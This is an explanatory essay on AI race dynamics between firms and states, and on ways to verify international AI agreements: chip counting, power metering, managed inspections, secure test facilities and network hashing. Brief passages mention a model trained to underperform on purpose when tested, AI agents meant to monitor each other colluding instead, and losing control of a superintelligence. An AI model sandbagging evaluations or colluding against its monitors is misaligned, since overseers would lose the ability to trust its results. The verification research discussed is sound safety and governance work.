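*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about danger, finding that when the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the shared risk does not affect whether a player races. One explanation is that a disaster harms a player equally whoever causes it, so it makes no difference to the choice between racing and waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's work it does make a difference, because one firm's restraint can lead the other to hold back as well, which makes a disaster less likely. This can happen only if the other firm can see the restraint.

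### The effect of hidden internal models

Fudenberg and Koh extend their analysis to AI models that firms keep hidden by assuming that rivals learn of a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, when the firm releases its new AI. A firm that has promised to pace itself can then cheat by racing until its rival finds out.

Suppose that safety research advances at half of racing speed and that a rival takes 12 months to discover cheating. By then the cheat has made 12 months' worth of racing progress and the rival has made six, so the cheat leads by six months of racing. The rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both are moving at top speed. In general, the lead is the detection lag multiplied by (1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed. At the same g, a three-month lag would give the cheat a lead of only six weeks.

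Whether this ruins pacing depends on the danger. If the danger is low, pacing fails even with a very short lag. If it is high enough, pacing can last however long the lag is, since a firm would not want to get ahead of safety research anyway. At levels in between, the firms can keep pacing only if the lag is short enough. The table applies the paper's formula to the example above, with a discount rate of 3, a constant danger once AI is ahead of safety research, and time measured in years.

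| Danger | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | About 1 month |
| 0.7 | About 2 months |
| 0.9 | About 7 months |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

These figures are illustrative. A danger of 0.6 means about a 45% chance of disaster within a year. Firms would take that risk only because, in this example, racing multiplies their profits by about 2.7 each year. If AI were less profitable, they would start to hold back at a lower level of danger.

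Racing remains an equilibrium however quickly firms can see each other's progress, so two firms that expect each other to race will do so even if the lag is only days. But a shorter lag makes a promise to pace themselves worth keeping, so Fudenberg and Koh think firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

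The model probably understates the problem of hidden AI models in two ways. It assumes that an AI model creates no danger until its release, but the accidents of summer 2026 happened during tests. It also assumes that a firm's top speed never changes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) instead assumes that research speeds up as AI models improve, because AI helps with AI research. A cheat with a strong internal model might then gain more than six months from a year of secrecy.

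A third simplification, that firms in the model never misread what they see, makes observation look better than it is. In the middle region, firms keep pacing because any departure would start a race that lasts forever. With tests as uncertain as today's, one firm could mistake a rival's lucky result for cheating and start that race by accident.

### How quickly each side must notice

The earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, instead examines whether a firm can see that its rival has stopped. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger comes from developing more advanced AI, not from having it, so it ends once both have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a firm that stops at that level knows its rival will notice and do the same.

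If the news takes time, the firm that stops first falls behind and stays exposed to the dangers its rival creates. When the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms never to stop, which makes disaster certain. If the news travels fast enough, both eventually stop, and the expected distance by which they overshoot the safe stopping point shrinks roughly in line with the delay.

In the paper's main example, with time measured in years, the news is too slow only if it takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Two firms sure of each other's good sense would therefore need very little monitoring. The example assumes a very dangerous technology, which gives both firms a strong reason to stop.

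Distrust changes this. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it to race whatever happens. Faster news then has an unexpected effect:

| Average delay before a firm notices that its rival has stopped | Outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| More than about 28 months | Rational firms may stop together or may race forever |
| About 7 to 28 months | They always race forever |
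| Less than about 7 months | Stopping first can pay, so endless racing becomes less likely |

When firms are slow to learn whether a rival has stopped, a rational firm that wants to stop gains little by waiting to find out. As the news gets faster, a firm loses less by waiting, so each waits for the other and neither stops. A firm will stop first only when the news is faster still, because a rational rival will then follow quickly.

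By the same formulas, this reversal occurs only if firms put the chance that their rival is rational between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never rules out stopping, and below about 5%, no amount of monitoring guarantees stopping. The reversal is therefore a weak objection to monitoring in general, but a better one to partial monitoring between governments that deeply distrust each other.

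### Knowing a level and watching for changes

The models conflict less than they seem to, because they deal with different kinds of information. Emery-Xu and colleagues model states that learn each other's capabilities once and then choose how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that keep watching each other, so a firm that speeds up has to expect a response.

Suppose A announces that its best internal model is one month ahead of B's. If they have no agreement and winning the race would be decisive, B now knows it could take the lead by hurrying a little. A safety warning that reveals A's lead could have a similar effect. But suppose both have agreed to limit their pace, and each would notice within weeks if the other sped up. Neither could gain much by cheating, so each has a reason to keep its promise.

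The same fact about a rival's progress can therefore be dangerous or useful, depending on what the two states have already agreed. Being nearly level is the worst situation in a decisive one-off race, but it also lets Fudenberg and Koh's firms pace most simply, since neither has to wait for the other. This suggests that A and B should agree on how to limit development and check on each other before they publish how close they are. It would help if inspectors could report whether a state had kept to the limit without revealing its exact capability.

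The result is harder to apply to governments. Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers model firms that want profits, though the economists think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. Losing the lead costs a firm some income, but it may make a government fear for its survival. As with safety warnings, a government also has harsher responses available than speeding up.

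Pacing also places a greater burden on the leader, which in the model may have to wait while its rival races to catch up. If the United States is the leader, it would have to let China draw level, and it might refuse even if it could see everything China was doing.

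## What a state loses by disclosing

Suppose states A and B agree to slow AI development together and to let inspectors check. To confirm that A is keeping to the limit, B's inspectors have to go into A's data centres. While there, they may also learn how the buildings are guarded, which military systems run on the same computers and how far A's army has got with AI. This is the strongest argument for secrecy, because A could lose these secrets even if it kept the agreement.

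### When no amount of openness works

The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of everything it produced. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not agree to spend less while keeping the same balance of military power. The usual explanation, that each fears the other would cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting its rival inspect its forces. A state that refuses inspection must have some other reason.

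Coe and Vaynman find the reason with a formal model in which one state may arm and another checks. If A promises not to build a certain kind of military AI and B does the checking, the agreement has to meet two conditions:

- Transparency: B must be likely enough to catch A cheating that A prefers to comply.
- Security: what B learns must not make B prefer attacking A, or arming against it, to keeping the agreement.

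Here is an example with invented numbers. A would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 20 if B caught it, so A complies only if B has at least a 60% chance of catching it. Without inspections, the agreement is worth 25 more to B than attacking A. But for every 10 percentage points that inspections add to the chance of catching A, they also reveal enough about A's defences to make an attack worth 5 more to B. Above 50%, B would rather attack, so no inspection scheme can both deter A from cheating and keep B from attacking.

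If the inspectors learned less incidental information, so that each 10-percentage-point increase in the chance raised the value of an attack by only 3, any chance between 60% and about 83% would work. If B's satellites and spies gave it a 60% chance on their own, A would not have to admit inspectors.

In the model, the obstacle to agreement is a commitment problem on the inspector's side. Inspections show B more than whether A is cheating, and B cannot bind itself not to use the other information. If inspections revealed only whether A was cheating, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could inspect more closely.

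One of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office that hid those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the palaces large enough to conceal weapons work were the ones he lived in. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sites tied to his security, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

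Coe and Vaynman reject the earlier explanation that Saddam wanted his enemies to think he might be armed, but he could have had both motives. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is hard to know, since the United States had been trying to overthrow Saddam anyway.

A state may also want to hide how weak it is. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a battleship being built. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspections, and Britain resisted them. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against Germany, and the French would have stopped believing that promise if inspections had shown them how low the stocks were.

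Governments can misjudge how much they would lose by allowing inspections. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors look for intermediate-range missiles anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept this on its own soil. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections that both sides could accept.

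The three rivalries Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered in important cases, though it was not necessarily the main obstacle in all three.

### Where AI falls

The trade-off is more severe for some technologies than for others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rated 24 military technologies on how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use and on how widely armies and the economy use them. Hickey applies the same two properties to AI.

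| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few problems | Warships and combat aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". The only agreement they found there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

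Satellites moved into the dead zone between the 1960s and the late 1970s. In the 1960s, American analysts could tell a scientific satellite from an armed one, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without arranging inspections. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless, and three rounds of talks failed. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration admitted that inspections might help but warned that they could reveal secrets about other systems.

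Inspections can work even when military and civilian uses look alike, as they do with nuclear technology. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, so inspectors need to see a great deal. But nuclear plants are separate from the rest of a state's military and economy, so inspecting them reveals little about its tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and expect international controls on military AI to fail. They base this forecast on analogy, since AI is not among the 24 technologies. Their rules would probably exclude it, because they leave out technologies that only improve other weapons. They also say that states may have failed to limit such technologies because they had little to gain from limits. If so, the lack of past agreements is weaker evidence about AI, because states may have more to gain from limiting a technology when an accident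 could harm both sides.

One alternative is to regulate how states use AI instead of what AI they have. State B doesn't need to inspect state A's software to see whether it has attacked a hospital, but B finds out only after the attack.

### Secrets that survive being known

A state can also lose a capability by disclosing it, as in the earlier example of the flaws in B's air defences. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives the example of American methods for tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. The United States kept these methods secret for fear that the Soviet Union would make its submarines quieter. A spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviet Union responded, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost.

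But a state cannot use such a capability to deter a rival that does not know about it. In their later article *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it has a substitute for that capability and its rival would struggle to respond. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released its recordings of Soviet air defence radio. It had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence bureaucracy was unlikely to overhaul its communications.

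Both conditions can be applied to AI. The three cases below are applications of the theory and not reports of what states have done.

| A's capability | Does A have a substitute? | Can B respond cheaply? | What A can afford to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw that AI has found in B's software | Yes, if the AI can find more | Yes, with a patch | That it can find flaws, but not which ones |
| A large data centre | Not quickly | No, if B has to build one too | Its size and location, but not its layout or security |
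| A battlefield targeting system | Perhaps | Partly, with decoys or jamming | That it hits its targets, but not how it finds them |

AI may change the first case. When experts needed months to find a serious software flaw, each one was valuable. If an AI model finds dozens, A can disclose one as proof and keep the rest secret. But B can then use its own AI to search the same software, so A may lose some of the flaws it kept even if its announcement is vague.

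The outside of a data centre is the easiest thing for a state to reveal, because satellites can see it anyway. Revealing the inside is riskier, because a floor plan that helps an inspector count chips could also help a saboteur.

With the targeting system, A could try to show the effect and hide the method. The United States apparently did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. It let the Soviet Union learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat stealth. Hiding the method is harder for A if the system has already been used in a war, where B can watch what it hits and misses. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's article in *Article Review 145*, adds that troops who never practise with a secret weapon may use it badly. That danger seems especially great for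 AI, whose failures often appear only in conditions that nobody tested.

Timing also matters, because if A reveals a weapon too soon, B can copy or counter it, and if A waits too long, it loses the chance to influence B. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, 2024), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, uses a formal model to examine when a state should reveal a secret weapon in a crisis. It identifies three situations: when revealing the weapon can replace military action, when it might restrain a reckless rival, and when the state needs to make up for setbacks in another war.

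These reasons to disclose do not make a disclosure trustworthy. According to *Selective Disclosure* (Mahnken, 2020), a state may reveal a weapon to make rivals waste money on defences against something they only partly understand. A government that knows this has good reason to doubt whatever its rival chooses to reveal.

### Openness in a crisis

Openness can do harm even when it gives away no military secret. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), the political scientists Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord studied seven crises between the War of 1812 and the Sino-Soviet border clashes of 1969. According to Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, neither side wanted war in any of them, but war broke out in four. Finel and Lord argue that openness can make a crisis worse by revealing hostility, or by producing so much noise that the rival misses the important message.

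This could happen with AI. Suppose A wants to calm B after an accident. A's foreign minister proposes talks, but on the same day a general boasts about AI-guided swarms, a senator demands supremacy and two companies announce record test scores. B sees all of this and has to guess who speaks for A.

Seven crises cannot show whether openness is harmful overall, because any crisis that openness prevented would not be among them. Bell (2013) studied many more countries in *What you don't know can hurt you*, using data on how much access they gave foreign media between 1982 and 1999, and argued that more open governments are less likely to start conflicts. Lord herself later wrote that transparency is good for international politics on balance, though not "an easy route to peace".

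### Does a weaker state have to reveal as much?

Chinese officials and scholars have long argued that states should first be clear about their intentions, and that a weaker state cannot be expected to reveal as much about its capabilities as a stronger one. A strong state impresses its rivals by publishing the size of its arsenal, but a weak state that does the same may be telling them how many targets they need to hit. China has applied this to nuclear weapons by promising never to use them first while saying little about how many it has.

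The United States replies that intentions can change much faster than arsenals, so a promise means little if nobody can see the forces behind it. China's recent nuclear expansion, for example, has made some observers doubt its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon has complained for years that China's secrecy about its military build-up invites miscalculation.

The example of Britain, which had little to show, supports the Chinese argument that openness hurts a weak state more. But a state that stays closed until it has caught up is asking its rival to give up the rival's lead before learning anything. Vaynman and Volpe think China seems unwilling to consider arms control before it catches up with the United States.

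The two countries do not fit these roles neatly in AI. China appears to be behind, but its open-weight models make its capabilities easier to measure than American ones. The companies choose to publish the weights for commercial reasons, and doing so reveals nothing about how the Chinese army uses AI. The United States has been unusually clear about its intentions, but not in the way China was asking for. In a January 2026 memorandum, the Pentagon announced that it wanted military AI "dominance".

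When the United States and China have agreed on something about AI, they have started with intentions. In November 2024 they agreed that humans would keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't require either government to reveal anything about its AI, but neither can easily check that the other is complying.

### Whether superintelligence is worth more than the secrets

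Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an agreement not to build superintelligence would be worth far more than the ordinary benefits of arms control, such as lower military spending, so states should accept the loss of some secrets to get it. Most calls for a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that, if so, racing is extremely dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project. A system able to defeat every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and if they kept control, a handful of people would hold overwhelming power over their own country.

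In one example, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence.

Now suppose that inspections would cut the 20% risk from holding back to 5%, but would also reveal secrets that add a 3% chance of an equally bad defeat. (These two inspection figures are invented.) The total risk from holding back is then about 8%, which is less than the 10% chance of losing control in a race, so the United States should accept the inspections. But if American leaders thought the chance of losing control was only 4%, they would do better to race and keep their secrets. The reply therefore works only for governments that think racing is riskier than holding back under inspections.

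Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely a loss of control is. They think the other dangers of a race are enough to make both states prefer restraint, if each trusts the other to hold back. That assumes both governments see the dangers the same way. If B were confident that it could control a superintelligence and win the race, A's fear would not stop B from racing.

They accept that controls on AI in general are unlikely to work, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But they expect a superintelligence project to stand out from civilian AI, because it would need the largest data centres. They also expect it to be easy to isolate, because no army or economy would depend on a system that did not exist yet. States could reduce the risk further by keeping the computers that train it apart from those that run military AI.

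This is the weakest part of the argument. Companies use very large data centres to train frontier models for paying customers, and a project to build superintelligence might look much like work on the next commercial model. Although the economy does not depend on superintelligence, it depends on the models that may lead to it. Katzke and Futerman themselves note that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power.

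Katzke and Futerman also say that monitoring large data centres by satellite would give away nothing new, because the buildings are already visible from above. But to find out whether A is training a superintelligence inside, B has to send in inspectors, and by Katzke and Futerman's account, B may be considering an attack on those data centres. B is less likely to use what it learns against A if it benefits greatly from the agreement, though it could still do so.

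### What gives away the least

A government can reveal some information and withhold the rest. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without permission. Both sides gained from fewer accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, look for similar opportunities in AI. They ask whether each kind of joint work could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give a partner the chance to do damage. They judge it easier to cooperate on shared procedures and verification research than on shared infrastructure and model testing. The table extends their reasoning to the information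 itself, from least to most sensitive. The last row goes beyond the areas they compare.

| Information | What a rival could learn or do |
|---|---|
| Definitions and procedures, such as what counts as an AI incident | Very little, because both sides write down what they already know |
| Methods for checking claims, such as how much computing power a training run used | Possibly details of chips and their weak points, or a chance to hide a back door in the method |
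| Shared software and computers | Little from simple testing software, but a partner could misuse shared computers to build more capable AI |
| Tests of whether AI could help with weapons or cyberattacks | Facts about the weapons, or about weaknesses in a country's own networks |
| Model weights, unpatched flaws and the security of data centres | How to copy the AI, use the flaws or steal the weights |

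The order is a judgement, and much depends on how detailed a disclosure is. A and B could safely agree that every serious break-in by an AI model counts as an incident, but a full report of one break-in might include the flaw that the model used, which belongs in the last row until someone fixes it.

Which disclosures would hurt a state most also differs between countries. The Chinese company Z.ai has published the weights of GLM-5.2, so China gives up nothing more when American testers study them. The United States would give up a great deal by handing China the weights of a closed model.

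## Proving claims about AI without revealing secrets

If state B's inspectors could find out whether state A was keeping an agreement and learn nothing else, A would have far less reason to keep them out. Engineers are trying to make this possible for AI, using ideas from cryptography and nuclear arms control. Two reports from July 2025 set out most of the options. For *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to defeat each method. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) matched methods to the agreements states might want. Both reports rely on technical analysis and on analogies with arms control, because no two rival states have yet set up a system for verifying each other's AI.

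A might want to prove something about a system that B already knows about, such as that a model won't help anyone design a virus. It might also want to prove that it has no systems besides those it has declared. Harack and colleagues explain that this second claim is harder to prove. A can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it once, but to prove that it lacks one, it has to rule out every place where the capability could be. Even if A opens every data centre on its list, B will still wonder whether there are others.

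Baker and colleagues divide the task into four checks. B has to confirm that A's declared work took place as described, that this work followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that A has no undeclared ones. If A wanted to cheat, it would choose the method least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check. For example, if three of the checks would each catch A 95% of the time but the search for hidden data centres would succeed only 30% of the time, A would build a hidden data centre.

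The table lists the main methods. The last column is a judgement based on the two reports and on later work.

| Method | What B learns | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How many chips A has, and where | Usable now in known buildings, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Measuring power use | Roughly how busy the chips are | Meters exist, but converting readings into amounts of computing needs research |
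| On-site inspection | Whatever the inspectors can see | Usable now |
| Tests on private data in a secure facility | A score, or just "pass" or "fail" | Tried with a company, but not between rival states |
| Chips that log their own work | Whatever the two sides agree to log | Partly available, but not secure against a major power |
| A trusted third party | Whatever the third party passes on | Familiar in other fields, but not yet available for AI |

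### Counting chips, measuring power and letting inspectors in

Most proposals start with chips because counting them is useful, unlike counting copies of a model. B could track the chips from the factory until A destroys them, checking a random sample along the way. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, because checking smaller projects would intrude on ordinary computer users.

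Power meters help show what the chips are doing. A busy chip draws more power than an idle one, so if A's declared work should need 60 megawatts and the data centre draws 90, A would need to explain the difference. A meter on every chip would give the best readings, but B would need millions of them. One meter for each rack would be cheaper but less accurate. Power readings can also help distinguish training a model from running it, but they do not identify the model.

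Inspectors who count chips, read meters and look for rooms missing from the floor plan may also learn things the host wants to keep secret, such as when the guards change shifts. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with this problem through managed access. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host has to cooperate, but it may cover sensitive equipment, clear papers off desks, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for certain listed chemicals. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some of the buildings at random rather than inspect them all. If it denies them access to an area, it must make every reasonable effort to settle their doubts in another way.

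At a data centre, A could hide the security desk and the network diagrams, let the inspectors choose 50 racks from a numbered list, and let them read only the chips' serial numbers. However, no member demanded such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so it is unclear how well managed access would work in a real dispute.

### Tests that release only the result

Suppose A has a model that it will not show anyone, and B has a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons. B does not want to show A the test, because the questions contain dangerous knowledge and A could train its model to pass them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how the two sides could run the test anyway. Applied to this case, the procedure has four steps:

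1. A's data centre computes a hash of the model, which is a short fingerprint, and sends it to B. B can't reconstruct the model from the hash, but a different model would have a different hash, so A can't swap models later.
2. A and B both read the program that will run the test, and agree on what it may output.
3. A loads its model, and B its test, into a data centre that both sides guard.
4. The program checks that the model matches the hash, runs the test and outputs only the result.

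In a similar design by Baker and colleagues, B supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the result, and A controls everything that leaves the building.

OpenMined (a non-profit), UK AISI and Anthropic have run a small trial of this kind using confidential computing, a feature of some commercial chips that lets an agreed program process data without showing it to the other parties. Harack thinks companies and AI safety institutes could use the approach widely today, but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from a determined attack by the United States or China. The result also depends on the quality of the test. For example, A might have trained its model to do badly on purpose whenever it seems to be being tested.

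### Monitoring inside and outside the chip

AI chips could also record their own work. A feature called secure boot stops a chip from starting with unapproved software. The approved software can log what the chip computes and sign the log with a secret key stored in the chip, which makes the log hard to forge.

This could give B the most precise account of what A's chips did, but B would have to trust hardware that A controls and may have designed. The security record of chips so far is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security features in 2020, and that Intel counted 55 flaws in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Makers usually can't fix hardware flaws after a sale, and replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

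An alternative is to monitor the cables between the chips. A working draft, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, proposes splitting the light in a data centre's fibre-optic cables so that separate devices can compute hashes of all the traffic. B keeps the hashes and later picks some at random, and A has to load the matching data into a sealed facility for checking. Each side needs to trust only its own processors, and both can inspect the splitters, which are simple optical parts. The draft's target is a monitoring cost below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. A related design, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

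### Did this data centre run a forbidden training job?

Suppose A and B have agreed not to use more than 3 million chip-days to train any model, where a chip-day is one AI chip working for one day. A wants to prove that it did not break this limit at its largest data centre over 90 days. The numbers are invented, but the steps combine methods from the proposals above.

1. **Count.** B's inspectors check a random sample of racks and confirm that the data centre has 100,000 chips. It therefore had 9 million chip-days available, three times the limit.
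2. **Record.** Throughout the 90 days, devices on the network send B hashes of the traffic.
3. **Declare.** A then states what the chips did. They spent 7 million chip-days answering customers' requests and 1 million training a permitted model, and they were idle for the other 1 million.
4. **Measure.** B compares this declaration with the power meters, which could miss up to 0.9 million chip-days of extra work.
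5. **Sample.** B picks pieces of the declared work at random. A loads the original data into the secure facility, where a program checks the data against the hashes, runs the work again and reports only whether the results match.

The hardest case for B is A secretly extending the permitted training job. A could hide 0.9 million chip-days in the meters' margin of error, bringing the job to 1.9 million. To exceed the limit, it would have to disguise at least another 1.1 million as customers' requests, so about 16% of the declared requests would be false. If the program recognises every false piece, 20 random pieces would all look genuine about 3% of the time, and 40 pieces about 0.1% of the time.

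B learns how many chips the data centre has and how A divided their time, but does not see the model, the training data or any customer's messages. If A wants to keep the division of time secret too, the program could do the calculation and report only that the job stayed within the limit.

Some pieces will fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a hardware fault. If one piece in 1,000 fails this way, and B checks 40 pieces at each of 50 data centres every quarter, B will get about two false alarms each time. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* therefore recommends that both sides agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch until they can attribute it to error or cheating.

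A could also spread a forbidden job over several data centres or several quarters. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to split training between sites with little loss of efficiency. B would therefore need a running total for each model across all of A's data centres. The two sides would also have to revise the limit as better algorithms get more out of each chip-day.

### The data centre that is not on the list

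B still does not know whether A has another data centre. Suppose B estimates from sales records that A has acquired between 1 million and 1.1 million chips, and A has shown it 1 million. A could have up to 100,000 more, as many as in the data centre above, and they could reach the limit in 30 days. B would gain more from a better count of A's chips than from better power meters, which would not detect the undisclosed ones. Harack and colleagues point out that the more chips B can account for, the smaller any hidden project must be.

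B could also learn about a hidden project from the people who work on it. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and a hidden project would need builders and technicians too. B could start interviewing staff and setting up whistleblower channels without new technology. But nobody knows how reliable these methods would be against a small, loyal team, and the team can shrink as AI does more of the research.

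A state that learns about a hidden data centre from a spy may have to withhold the evidence to protect the spy. In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that governments often keep quiet about rule-breaking to protect their sources, and that they share more with international bodies that can keep secrets. In February 1993, for example, the governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied American satellite photographs of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed meeting. They called for a special inspection, which North Korea refused.

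An agency for AI could take B's tip, ask A in its own name for an inspection, and report only what its inspectors found. It could also run the secure facility. However, the states with the best spies would decide which suspicions the agency heard about, and the public could not check the evidence. A would also worry about spies among the inspectors, as Iraq did with good reason. A host that both sides trust may be hard to find. In September 2026, *AI needs trust*, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposed that Australia could provide the verification, but China might object that Australia is an American ally.

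### Trying out the methods before a treaty

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States put off ratifying the treaty because its officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. American officials wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. Soviet officials preferred to use seismographs.

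In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried both methods. Soviet scientists helped measure an American explosion in Nevada in August, and American scientists did the same at a Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in September. A cable so close to a bomb might also have picked up signals about the bomb's design, so the rules the two countries signed in 1990 let the host block those signals with devices. The treaty came into force that December.

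A and B could hold a similar trial for AI before they agree on any limits. A would run a harmless training job of a known size, B's engineers would estimate the size from their meters, and then they would swap roles. This would show the meters' actual margin of error. Both states should also ask their engineers to try to cheat, because a training job is much easier to disguise than a nuclear explosion.

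The 2026 pilots are much smaller. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a test on two servers with 16 chips in total. An independent team will try to defeat the monitoring without showing Lucid its plan in advance, and the results will be public even if the monitoring fails. The test is a good way to find weaknesses, but it will not show whether the methods work with thousands of chips or against a government.

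In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They thought monitoring equipment outside the chips might take only months of focused work. They were much less hopeful about AI in weapons, because weapons move around and armies guard them closely. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, reported that the tools were still not ready in December 2026. If states agreed to pause AI training now, they would therefore probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres run again for permitted work.

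### Disclosing only to a state that has promised not to exploit it

Sometimes A cannot prove its claim without revealing something that B could exploit, as in the earlier example where A's AI was strong because it had found flaws in B's air defences. A was better off keeping the flaws secret and fighting than letting B fix them.

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton model players who can choose to reveal private information only if the other player has committed not to exploit it. They prove that, under certain conditions, this lets the players reach efficient outcomes, in which neither could do better without the other doing worse. Unconditional disclosure may not achieve this, because a player who expects the other to exploit the information will not reveal it.

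Suppose B binds itself to give A 65 of the prize and leave the flaws alone if A proves that it is strong, and to offer 40 if it does not. With the earlier numbers, nobody is worse off:

| | Without the commitment | With the commitment |
|---|---|---|
| A's payoff if it is strong | 60, from war | 65 |
| A's payoff if it is weak | 40 | 40 |
| B's average payoff | 46.7 | 51.7 |
| Chance of war | 33% | 0% |

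But B will be tempted to break its word. Once it has seen the flaws, B could fix them, offer A only 50, and keep 50 for itself instead of 35.

In theory, the players could solve this problem if they were computer programs that could read each other's code before acting. A program equilibrium is a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by switching programs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) discusses a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Nobody can exploit this program, yet two copies of it will cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs.

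Real players seldom see each other's code in full. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies programs that have only partial information about each other. The experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both players gain if both cooperate but each is tempted to betray the other. Greater transparency made more cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because they worry that AI agents that ought to check one another might collude instead.

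Critch and colleagues compare institutions to programs because outsiders can sometimes read an institution's rules, as one company can read another's bylaws. But a state can't be read like a program, because B's laws don't determine what its generals would do with a list of flaws, and B can change its laws.

The closest real approximation is probably the secure facility. B would load a copy of its air defence software, and A would load its evidence of flaws in it. A program that both sides had read would test whether the flaws were real, output only "strong" or "weak", and then delete everything. B would not have to promise not to fix the flaws, because it would never see them. However, the answer "strong" would tell B that its air defences had flaws, and B could use its own AI to look for them. A would be safe only if it expected that search to take longer than the negotiations.

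## Exchanges between rival governments: warnings, hotlines and notifications

Rival governments can give each other notice of a military exercise or phone each other after an accident, even though nobody has yet built a secure facility where they could test each other's claims about AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to open a channel for such exchanges about AI incidents.

### Why small exchanges last longer than large ones

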